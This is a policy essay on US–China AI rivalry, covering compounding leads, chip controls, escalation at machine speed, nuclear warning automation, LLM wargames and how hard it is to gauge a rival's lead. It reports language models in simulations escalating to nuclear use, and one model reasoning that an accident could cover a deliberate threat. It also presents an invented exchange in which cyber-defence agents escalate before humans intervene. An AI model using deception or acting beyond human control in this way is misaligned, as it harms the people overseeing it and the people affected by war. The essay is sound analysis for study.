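A leading state can use its advantage only if it can turn that advantage into military power before its rival catches up. A seven-month lead might be enough in cyber operations, because agents could find and exploit flaws within weeks. The same lead in designing undersea sensors would help little if the sensor network took ten years to build, unless the lead grew in the meantime.

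*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a RAND report by the economist Tobias Sytsma, examines whether an early lead in AI would grow. It models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, imitation and the difficulty of investing quickly sometimes let the follower catch up. In other cases, a modest early lead compounded until the follower could no longer compete.

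The mechanism is easier to see in a much simpler model than Sytsma's. Suppose the gap between the two states stands at 100. Each year, the leader's advantages widen it by a fraction f, and imitation narrows it by a fraction m. The next year's gap is

100 × (1 + f − m).

If f is 0.5 and m is 0.7, the gap shrinks by a fifth every year, from 100 to about 33 after five years. If f is 0.7 and m is 0.5, it grows by a fifth every year and reaches about 249. A small error in either estimate can therefore reverse the forecast, which helps explain why well-informed people disagree about how long a lead would last.

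An intelligence explosion could make f large, but Sytsma finds other ways that don't require AI to improve itself. A state that uses AI widely gets more data and experience for improving it. It also earns more money, which it can spend on chips. Either loop could eventually leave the rival too far behind to recover, even without a dramatic breakthrough. This makes Mazarr's hope that gradual progress would prevent a decisive lead look less secure.

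However, the report makes the demanding assumptions that AGI can perfectly substitute for human labour, that owners can deploy it reliably, and that nobody loses control of it. When Epoch AI tested agents on its own office work, none of six leading models met the standard for an employee. That result and OpenAI's success rates suggest that the first two assumptions don't hold yet. A state would also have to turn its economic lead into a military one. Weisiger points out that even a state that won a conventional war might not get what it wanted, since the United States did not fail in Iraq and Afghanistan for lack of weapons.

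The Anthropic assessment is the most direct evidence for a large f. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and saw no significant bottleneck about to stop it. But a firm that doubles its pace doesn't necessarily gain a larger lead if its competitors double theirs, and OpenAI also reports rapidly rising use of agents.

Evidence for a large m comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and copy. In a June 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them were four months behind the best closed models and that the gap was widening slightly. In cyber capabilities, the lag was six to seven months in October. Epoch AI also found that in 2025 the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind. A rival can therefore wait about a year and get most of what the leader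 has released, without stealing anything. These comparisons understate the real lead because they leave out unreleased models. METR found, for example, that the AI behind Anthropic's acceleration was unreleased.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a rival seven months behind has agents that can handle tasks only about a quarter as long as the leader's. That might be enough to write good phishing emails but not to run an intrusion from start to finish. In some jobs, though, extra ability eventually stops helping. Once both sides' agents can find every important flaw in a piece of software, having better agents no longer gives either side an advantage at that task.

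A state can quickly close the gap in AI quality by stealing a better model, but it still needs chips to run it. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. Smuggling helps a little. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the discrepancy consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $30,000 each, that would buy about 100,000 chips, compared with the 3.4 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

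Chinese laboratories have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2.6, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

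Rented chips are less useful militarily than owned ones because the country that hosts a data centre can cut off a foreign customer in a crisis. China could use rented chips to develop models but couldn't count on them to run a wartime workforce. The rule is therefore likely to affect how quickly China's AI improves more than how many copies its army could run during a war. It does little to stop the spread of ideas and open models, and it gives Chinese firms another reason to build their own chips. If they succeed, the rule will have extended the American lead for a few years before shortening it.

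Controls of this kind also affect when the rival acts. Sytsma finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than after it has grown, and that an intelligence explosion is hard to stop once it has started. In the simple model, the same step sets the leader back for less time when the gap is larger. Suppose the gap grows by a fifth a year and the rival can take a step that reduces it by 10. The leader would need almost four years to recover if the gap was 20, but about seven months if it was 100. The step could be a crash programme to make chips, which threatens nobody directly, or sabotage. If Beijing believed the gap was still small but growing, it would have reason to move quickly with either.

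## Whether machine speed makes crises more likely to escalate

A government that fears falling behind can spend months deciding how to respond, but in a military crisis it may have only minutes, and the other side's AI agents could act many times every minute. The worry is that events would move faster than either government could follow, and that a war might start without anyone choosing it.

### Less time to decide

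A government that detects incoming missiles has only part of their flight time to decide how to respond. Suppose the missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, officers need eight minutes to detect and confirm the launch, and the state's own forces need seven to carry out an order. The president then has 15 minutes to decide. If faster missiles arrive in 20 minutes, the president has five. Horowitz adds that people in a hurry rely more on intuition and so make worse decisions.

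AI can also give leaders more time to decide. If software confirmed the launch in two minutes instead of eight, the president would have six more minutes to choose a response. A state's own AI tends to lengthen its decision time in this way, while its opponent's AI tends to shorten it, so a leader with much better AI could gain time while the rival lost it. Chinese researchers who expect American nuclear decisions to take 90 seconds or less fear something like this.

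### Machines that react to each other

Two automated systems can push each other into a conflict even when each follows sensible rules. In the invented exchange below, the leader and the rival are in a naval standoff. Both governments use AI agents to defend their military networks and allow the agents to disable any foreign computer that appears to be attacking.

| Time | What happens | Where a person could stop it |
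|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The leader's agents scan a supply server on the rival's network. The scan accidentally crashes it. | An officer could have banned such scans during the standoff. |
| 10:01 | The rival's agents classify the crash as an attack, disconnect the server and trace the scan to a relay computer. | There is little need to, since the agents have not yet damaged anything abroad. |
| 10:03 | The rival's agents disable the relay. They don't know that it also carries data from the leader's missile-warning satellites. | A rule that a person must approve attacks on foreign computers would stop the exchange here. |
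| 10:04 | The leader's agents notice the missing warning data and disable the network from which the attack came. | The same rule would work on the leader's side. |
| 10:06 | The rival loses contact with two missile brigades. Its agents attack the leader's regional command network. | A preset limit of one reply would have stopped the agents by now. |
| 10:10 | Duty officers on both sides read the first summaries. | Either could switch off their own agents, but the other side's might continue. |
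| 10:25 | Aides brief both presidents. | The presidents could call each other and agree on a joint halt. |

By 10:25 each president has an accurate report that the other side has attacked systems connected with nuclear weapons. The leader's president may not hear about the scan, which the agents logged as routine. This exchange is so dangerous because nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. Horowitz mentions that such sharing can put nuclear forces at risk even in a purely conventional conflict.

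The exchange would have been easiest to stop before 10:04, through rules written in advance rather than quick reactions. The approval rule would have delayed only the rival's counterattack, because its agents could still have defended it by disconnecting their own server at once. The delay would have mattered more if the scan had been the start of a real attack that the rival could stop only by disabling its source.

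The stock market provides a well-documented case of programs reacting to each other like this. On 6 May 2010 an American investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other. This increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

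The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price stopped falling and began to recover. Trouble continued in individual shares for some minutes, partly because many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading, leaving few buyers. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

The flash crash supports the claim that programs can produce a result none of their owners wants before people understand what is happening, but it is a poor guide to how such an episode would end between two armies. The exchange had authority over every trader and could stop them all at once. Nobody has that authority over two rival states, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. The firms that stopped trading separately also made matters worse for everyone else, while the common pause helped. An officer who switched off one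 side's agents at 10:10 would face a more serious version of this problem, because the other side might use the pause to attack.

### Orders given in advance

A government that doubts it will have time to decide in a crisis can decide beforehand, by planning to launch on warning (before the enemy's missiles land) or by delegating the authority to fire. Horowitz reports that by most accounts the Soviet Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, would notify the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack and, if nobody answered, transfer launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it.

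A government might also automate to make its threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because people have less control. Having less control would also make a mistake harder to stop.

A state that launches on warning depends heavily on its warning system, and a more accurate system could cause an accidental war that a less accurate one would not. Suppose that on each day of a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real attack, which the system would detect 99 per cent of the time, and a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm. An alarm then has only about a 9 per cent chance of being real, and a sensible president would wait. If AI cuts the daily chance of a false alarm to 1 in 1,000, an alarm is real about half the time, and a president who would have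 waited at 9 per cent might launch.

Nobody could be sure that warning software would have a lower error rate. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train it on simulated data, because there are too few real nuclear attacks to learn from. An enemy might also hack the software or feed it false signals.

A second warning system helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If two independent systems each raise a false alarm on 1 day in 100, they would both raise one by chance on only 1 day in 10,000, and a double alarm would be real about 91 per cent of the time. But if the second system is a copy of the first and repeats half of its mistakes, a double alarm is real only about 16 per cent of the time. A government with thousands of copies of one model could therefore receive thousands of matching reports and be only slightly better informed than it would be by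 one.

### No quiet hours

Crises managed by people have pauses in which officials sleep, wait for messages and sometimes change their minds. President Kennedy's advisers deliberated for days during the Cuban missile crisis, and according to Payne, their recorded meetings total 43 hours. AI agents that run continuously could fill these pauses with new events, which people would have to understand before they could respond.

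Agents also don't make the mistakes that tired people make, which is one of Horowitz's reasons for thinking that AI might reduce nuclear risk. The benefit depends on how many more moves the agents make. Suppose two governments make three moves a day between them, and each move has a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerously misread. The risk of at least one dangerous misreading is about 3 per cent a day. Agents that make one move a minute make 1,440 a day. To keep the daily risk at 3 per cent, they could cause a dangerous misreading only about once in 48,000 moves, so they would have to be 480 times more reliable than the people.

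This comparison overstates the risk from machines, because most of their moves would be trivial, such as blocking a suspicious address. A government could therefore let agents work around the clock inside its own networks while people handle anything an opponent might notice. This would keep most of the benefit of continuous defence and restore some of the pauses.

### Confidence in the second strike

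Horowitz thinks the danger depends mainly on how safe a state believes its own nuclear forces are. A government confident it could retaliate after an attack has little to gain from automating warning or launch and would add new risks of error, but one that expects to lose its missiles or command posts within minutes may accept those risks. He suggests this is why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of their nuclear systems, why Russia has been interested in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers, and why North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted to automate.

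His argument implies that when one state has a large lead in AI, its rival is more likely to automate, because the leader's agents search for the rival's missiles and make the rival less confident that it could retaliate. The rival also has the worse AI, so the most dangerous uses of the technology would tend to appear where the technology is least reliable.

The kind of government may also matter. Horowitz notes that autocrats often distrust their own armed forces and might want fewer people involved in a launch. An officer like Petrov, who correctly doubted the Soviet alarm of 1983, can keep a false warning from leading to a launch, but an autocrat may see such an officer as someone who could disobey an order.

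There are reasons for optimism too. Horowitz doubts that many states would fully automate early warning, because armed forces want weapons that work and political leaders want to control any use of nuclear weapons themselves. He also expects users' expectations of a new technology to match what it can do as they gain experience, though they may trust it too much at first and too little after some accidents.

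The first stage worries Horowitz most. In 2003 operators of American Patriot missile batteries trusted their system's identification of aircraft and killed members of friendly forces. He also cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and people who had it did worse than those who didn't. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report and followed its advice even when other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

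Users can learn how far to trust a system only if it stays the same for long enough. If AI agents improve every few months, or reconfigure themselves during a crisis, an officer's experience may be with a system that no longer exists. Horowitz argues, however, that fast progress could make accidents rarer. Even if a system fails less often, its remaining failures may become harder for people to anticipate.

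A government's confidence that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack explains its nuclear choices better than it explains the exchange between the two cyber defences. A government with well-hidden submarines might still let its agents hit back at foreign computers, and might even worry less about doing so. The submarines help at 10:25, because they let the president take a day to find out what happened.

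### Games with people and with language models

There has never been a military crisis between two states with large AI workforces, so researchers use wargames. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND described a wargame in which the United States, Japan and other states opposed China in a future crisis in East Asia. People made the decisions, but their forces included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, so an opponent might read a technical setting as a threat.

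This was a single exercise, and its designers and players had to imagine how the machines would behave. It shows that people can easily get into the kind of trouble the table describes, but not how often they would.

More recent studies let language models make the decisions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, offers a rare comparison with people. National security experts and simulated players faced the same two-move crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, and on the rest the models differed systematically from the experts. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers simulated a discussion among the players or simply asked for a team's actions. The simulated discussions had little real interaction, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background. The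 models are now long out of date, but the study still gives reason not to assume that a language model would decide as a cabinet would.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play opposing heads of state in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The games lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

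At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the opponent back down. It de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level. The models often reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 escalated further when there was a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight that had a deadline. Its highest move in a typical open-ended game was nuclear posturing, but with a deadline it went beyond threatening a strategic nuclear attack. If a fast-moving crisis convinces a model that time is running out, it may abandon the restraint it showed in slower tests. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. The deadline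 also ended the game, so a losing model had no later turns in which it could benefit from holding back.

Payne's program also simulated accidents, which occurred in 86 per cent of the games, by replacing a model's move with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident knew, so its opponent could not tell it from a deliberate attack. In one game, Claude reasoned that its own accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once.

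*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. Researchers from CSIS and Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing details such as which country the model was advising. They gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, though the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

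Part of the difference from Payne's 95 per cent arises because Payne counts games and the benchmark counts decisions. Payne's average game had about 16 turns and two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision had a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate in the benchmark, and the decisions were independent, 45 per cent of games would include nuclear use. A low rate per decision can therefore produce a high rate per crisis, and agents that act faster make more decisions. The rest of the difference presumably reflects the different models and Payne's more combative scenarios, in which every game had a winner.

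The models' advice in the benchmark was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and something milder in others. An official who asked an AI only once might not notice the inconsistency.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and they warn that answering multiple-choice questions is very different from how a government would use AI. When they added a "none of the above" option to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19 per cent of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Governments can do both in a real crisis, so a fixed list of options may make the models look cruder than they are.

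Neither 2026 study tested machine speed. Payne's models had a limited number of turns but no time limit, and the benchmark consisted of single questions. Simulated play is useful for finding ways a particular model can fail, such as mistaking an accident for an attack or abandoning restraint near a deadline. It can't establish the probability of a war, because that also depends on what officials would let the model do and whether they would follow its advice. Newer models have also surpassed the ones Payne tested and would need their own tests.

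### Agreements to keep people in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Presidents Biden and Xi made the best-known of these commitments in November 2024. It has no means of verification and covers only the final decision, so a president could still act on a false warning supplied by AI.

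It would also be easy to obey such a promise in name only. If agents send an officer 600 requests an hour, the officer has six seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council made a similar point to the broadcaster VOA about military AI in general. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Liao warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

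American and Chinese experts in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University proposed in 2026 that people should keep authority over certain cyberattacks, and that the two governments should have a hotline. The first proposal addresses the exchange in the table more directly than any promise about nuclear launch. But a rule covering only attacks on nuclear systems would have failed at 10:03, because the rival's agents didn't know what the relay carried. States could tell each other which computers to avoid, though this would also give an enemy a list of targets. A rule for all destructive action on foreign networks would be simpler, but governments would be less likely to accept it.

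The United States and China agreed to something like the hotline in September 2026. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. China's foreign ministry also reported plans for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A channel would help at 10:25, but it would help at 10:04 only if the agents had orders to pause until someone had used it.

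Horowitz has proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would tell each other in peacetime about the autonomous systems they deploy, so that an accident would be less surprising. He recognises that it is difficult to prove that an incident caused by software was an accident. States may also withhold the most useful details, because these could help a competitor improve its own systems.

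The agreement reported from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is less firm than the headlines suggested. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the next day, and in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gives two versions. The first is that people should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and the second is that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The difference matters because the first version would cover a decision to disable a relay computer, which would hardly count as a major operation under the second.

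VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to China's official account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. The same day, Trump, Xi and Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable. So both governments have publicly endorsed human control of AI in general terms, but the specific military promise rests on Bessent's account.

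Two days later, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, agreed in Geneva to draw up international rules on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the treaty's members decide by consensus, and the opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

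The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. Binding rules that required a person to approve each attack or mission could slow an exchange between drone fleets. They might not apply to cyber defences, since an agent that disables a computer doesn't directly kill anyone. Governments that want to prevent the exchange in the table would probably need a separate agreement, and the states least confident in their nuclear forces would have the most reason to refuse it.

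## Whether a rival can tell how far ahead the leader is

A rival has to rely on estimates when it chooses between attacking, racing and waiting. The hardest part of the preventive attack formula to estimate is d, the chance that the leader's advantage becomes decisive. The worked examples assumed a value for d, but no intelligence agency can measure it. A rival that overestimates d may attack a leader that posed little threat, and one that underestimates it may refuse to back down in a dispute it can't win.

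### The air samples of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and kept the test secret. According to an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the United States found out because American and British weather aircraft carried special paper filters that caught radioactive material from the explosion in the following days and weeks. Even then, some senior officials in Washington wouldn't believe that the American nuclear monopoly had ended until they saw corroborating intelligence.

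The fallout samples were hard to dispute because wind carries fallout across borders and little except a nuclear explosion produces it. According to the essay, nothing comparable is likely to reveal the first superintelligence, or the moment when AI systems start to improve themselves. The heat from a data centre doesn't show whether its agents are designing a better AI or writing advertisements. Governments may also take a while to agree that a system counts as superintelligent.

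This contrast works best for the first bomb. The filters showed that the Soviet Union could build one, but not how many it had. After the Soviet satellite Sputnik reached orbit in 1957, many Americans feared a "missile gap", although the United States was ahead. An analysis in the *National Interest* treats this as a lesson for AI, according to *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يختبر أمن العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Satellite photographs eventually settled the argument about missiles, but they can't show how skilled an AI agent is.

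### What a rival can count

A foreign government can see quite a lot of the leader's hardware, but much less of what the hardware does.

| What the rival wants to know | What it can observe | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips the leader has | Buildings, power lines, cooling equipment, chip sales | A company may rent a data centre in another country |
| How good the leader's AI is | Released models and published test scores | The best models may be unreleased |
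| How many copies are at work | Total power use | The same chips can train a model, serve customers or run research agents |
| How fast the AI is improving | Research papers and successive releases | Better algorithms leave no physical trace |
| What the agents are working on | Very little | Agents can switch from hospital sensors to submarine sensors overnight |

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects governments to keep making reasonable estimates of each other's computing power, since few companies make advanced chips and large data centres need a lot of electricity. But he doubts that even knowing exactly where the chips are would be enough, because outsiders may not know who controls them, what the owners use them for, or how efficient the algorithms are.

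Counting copies is especially difficult. The earlier estimate of how many agents the American government could run ranged from 860,000 to about 34 million, depending on the length of each request. An observer who counted every chip correctly would still face that fortyfold range.

Pruet and colleagues point out that science has depended on human researchers and massive investment, which gave governments a useful view of each other's progress. An AI might instead make an important discovery inside a small data centre, where an adversary would have almost no chance of noticing. Pruet and colleagues also suggest that AI could make other secrets harder to keep, because it can infer protected facts from unprotected ones. A rival's AI agents might learn something from electricity contracts, job adverts and shipping records. But if the leader has the better agents, it probably gains more from such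 inference than the rival does.

Agents that reconfigure themselves could soon make an on-site inspection out of date. If they replace half of their code and tools every month, only an eighth of what the inspectors examined will still be in use three months later. A count of the chips would stay accurate for much longer, so inspectors can verify how much hardware an AI workforce has more easily than what it can do.

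### Whether a fast approach is safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks that the most dangerous time is the approach to AGI, when states know that powerful AI is coming but not who has which capabilities. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she traces Jervis's security dilemma mainly to uncertainty. She compares this time to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. The comparable period for AI would be shorter if development were rapid and other states could follow it.

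Kreps also expects AGI to help governments understand each other once it arrives. It could simulate how an opponent would interpret a blockade, for example, or where economic sanctions might lead. Governments would build their own systems but could agree on common ways of testing them. If the systems' forecasts roughly matched, each side would be less likely to misread the other's signals.

Kreps's argument depends on what she calls a moderate level of transparency. Governments and competing companies would need to follow test results, the scale of training and similar signals well enough to correct their expectations, but they wouldn't need to see each other's code or training data. Kreps recognises that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that discloses its progress while its rival conceals its own may be at a disadvantage. China, for instance, might decide that secrecy gives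 it an edge. She hopes that states will disclose more in small, verifiable steps, since even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic miscalculation.

In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage argues that speed causes accidents and crises. He says that safe AI requires care and that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. In 2025, outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

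He sees a similar problem between states. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on deterrence theory, diplomacy and contacts between the two militaries. But AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months and frighten a government into attacking first. Brundage also warns of a "flash war" between automated systems, like the exchange between cyber defences described in the previous section.

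If each year of ambiguity carries a 2 per cent chance of war by miscalculation, the total risk is about 26 per cent over 15 years and only about 6 per cent over three, which favours Kreps. But if hurrying through in three years raised the yearly risk to 10 per cent, the total would be about 27 per cent. Shortening the period from 15 years to three therefore reduces the total risk only if it makes each year less than about five times as dangerous.

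The calculation also assumes that the danger ends when AGI arrives. That is doubtful if AGI gives one state a decisive advantage, because clear information would then confirm the rival's worst fear. Kreps's argument is much stronger if AGI brings no such advantage.

The two chapters also differ on dates. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to the pace Brundage predicted, so the long interim that worries Kreps may never happen. Her argument could still hold if the shorter interim is transparent enough.

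### What outsiders missed in 2026

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best available test of whether a rival can tell how far ahead the leader is. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing the people who build the models. The evidence that the company's pace had nearly doubled included three models better than any the public had seen. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and METR published its report on 5 November.

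The acceleration was easy to miss without the three internal models. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A foreign intelligence service could easily misjudge the pace as badly as these specialists in the same country did.

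Zvi thinks the specialists should have known that progress was speeding up, because people at the laboratories had been saying so publicly. That criticism is fair, but such statements would be less useful to a rival, which would have to decide whether a company describing its own success was giving a warning or advertising.

The investigation also shows that transparency is more convincing at home than abroad. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on this. An American official might, but an analyst in Beijing has little reason to trust an American nonprofit and may suspect that the redactions hide something worse.

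Even people with full access to a model may struggle to tell how capable it is. METR reported in November 2026 that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. One reason is that the tests have become too easy for the models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks it used for its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. When a model completes nearly all of them, testers have few failures to learn from.

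A test measures a model's failure rate much less precisely, in relative terms, when the model fails few tasks. If a model fails 50 of 100 tasks, its true failure rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. If it fails only two, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per cent, about a thirtyfold range. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that range spans more than 13 months of progress. METR has since built longer tasks, but it has to keep building them as models improve.

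Outsiders have also misjudged how much computing power goes into training. In his December statement for Anthropic, Kaplan said that public estimates for its models were typically too high. A rival's analyst who thinks a model took five times as much computing power as it did must also think the leader's algorithms are only a fifth as efficient as they are. The analyst will then underestimate how strong a model the leader could train with all the chips in the data centers visible from space.

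This evidence weakens Kreps's assumption more than her reasoning. Several of the signals she lists exist, including published evaluations and model disclosures, but in 2026 they gave even friendly observers late and imprecise information.

### Exercises in which players had to guess

RAND has tested how officials might handle such uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players advised the American president in a discussion led by someone acting as National Security Advisor. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then they learned that a leading American company wanted direct government support because it claimed to have already built AGI.

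The players couldn't check either claim, and their advice depended heavily on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought that having it first would bring an important advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. They also took more seriously options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Players more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues report that the players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage.

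Everyone in these exercises played the American side. Rich Girven writes in a RAND newsletter that the two-hour sessions are meant to improve preparation rather than predict events. Still, the results suggest that when evidence is poor, a government's response may depend on which officials take part in the decision, and a rival can't easily forecast that either.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, which dealt more directly with a state that thinks it is behind. American intelligence discovers that China has an AI called LING MAO that repairs software flaws at unprecedented speed, and the United States starts to lose its secret access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone companies, and the evidence suggests but does not prove that Beijing is responsible. Over six sessions, many players wanted to sabotage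 the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it. They had no reliable intelligence on what the system could do, and they didn't know how far comparable American models had progressed.

The first sign of danger in this scenario was that China had repaired its own computers. The repairs were defensive and would harm only those who had already broken in, but the players took them as evidence of a possibly decisive advantage. Because the scenario later included attacks, it is hard to say how much the repairs alone would have frightened the players.

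In RAND's Breakwater game, competitors in an AI race can attack each other's programmes. RAND designed it to find out when a state would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and which conditions make the competition more or less stable. RAND described its findings as of April 2026 as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they can't yet settle the disagreement between Kreps and Brundage. To settle it, the researchers could run the game with slow and fast progress, and with good and bad information, and compare how often players attack.

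### False alarms and missed warnings

A state that acts on a poor estimate of the leader's lead can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, and changing its threshold for action reduces one risk but increases the other. Suppose a rival will attack if it believes the leader is more than 12 months ahead, and its estimates are typically off by six months (one standard deviation). If the true lead is six months, the rival has a 16 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the true lead is 18 months, it has the same chance of missing the danger. Raising the threshold to 15 months would cut false alarms to 7 per cent but increase missed warnings to 31 per cent. Keeping the threshold at 12 months and halving the error in the estimates would reduce both to about 2 per cent.

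The chance of at least one false alarm also grows over time. If the first rival made a new estimate every three months and the errors were independent, it would have a 75 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in two years. Real errors would tend to repeat from one estimate to the next, so the true figure would be lower, but the growing risk is a good reason to share Kreps's dislike of a long ambiguous period.

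AI can cause false alarms as well as be the subject of them. On 26 September 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Al Bayan's account of the *National Interest* analysis. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned of the mistake. A boarding party could have inspected the ship's cargo, but a state would have no obvious way, before acting, to check a similar report that a data centre had begun an intelligence explosion.

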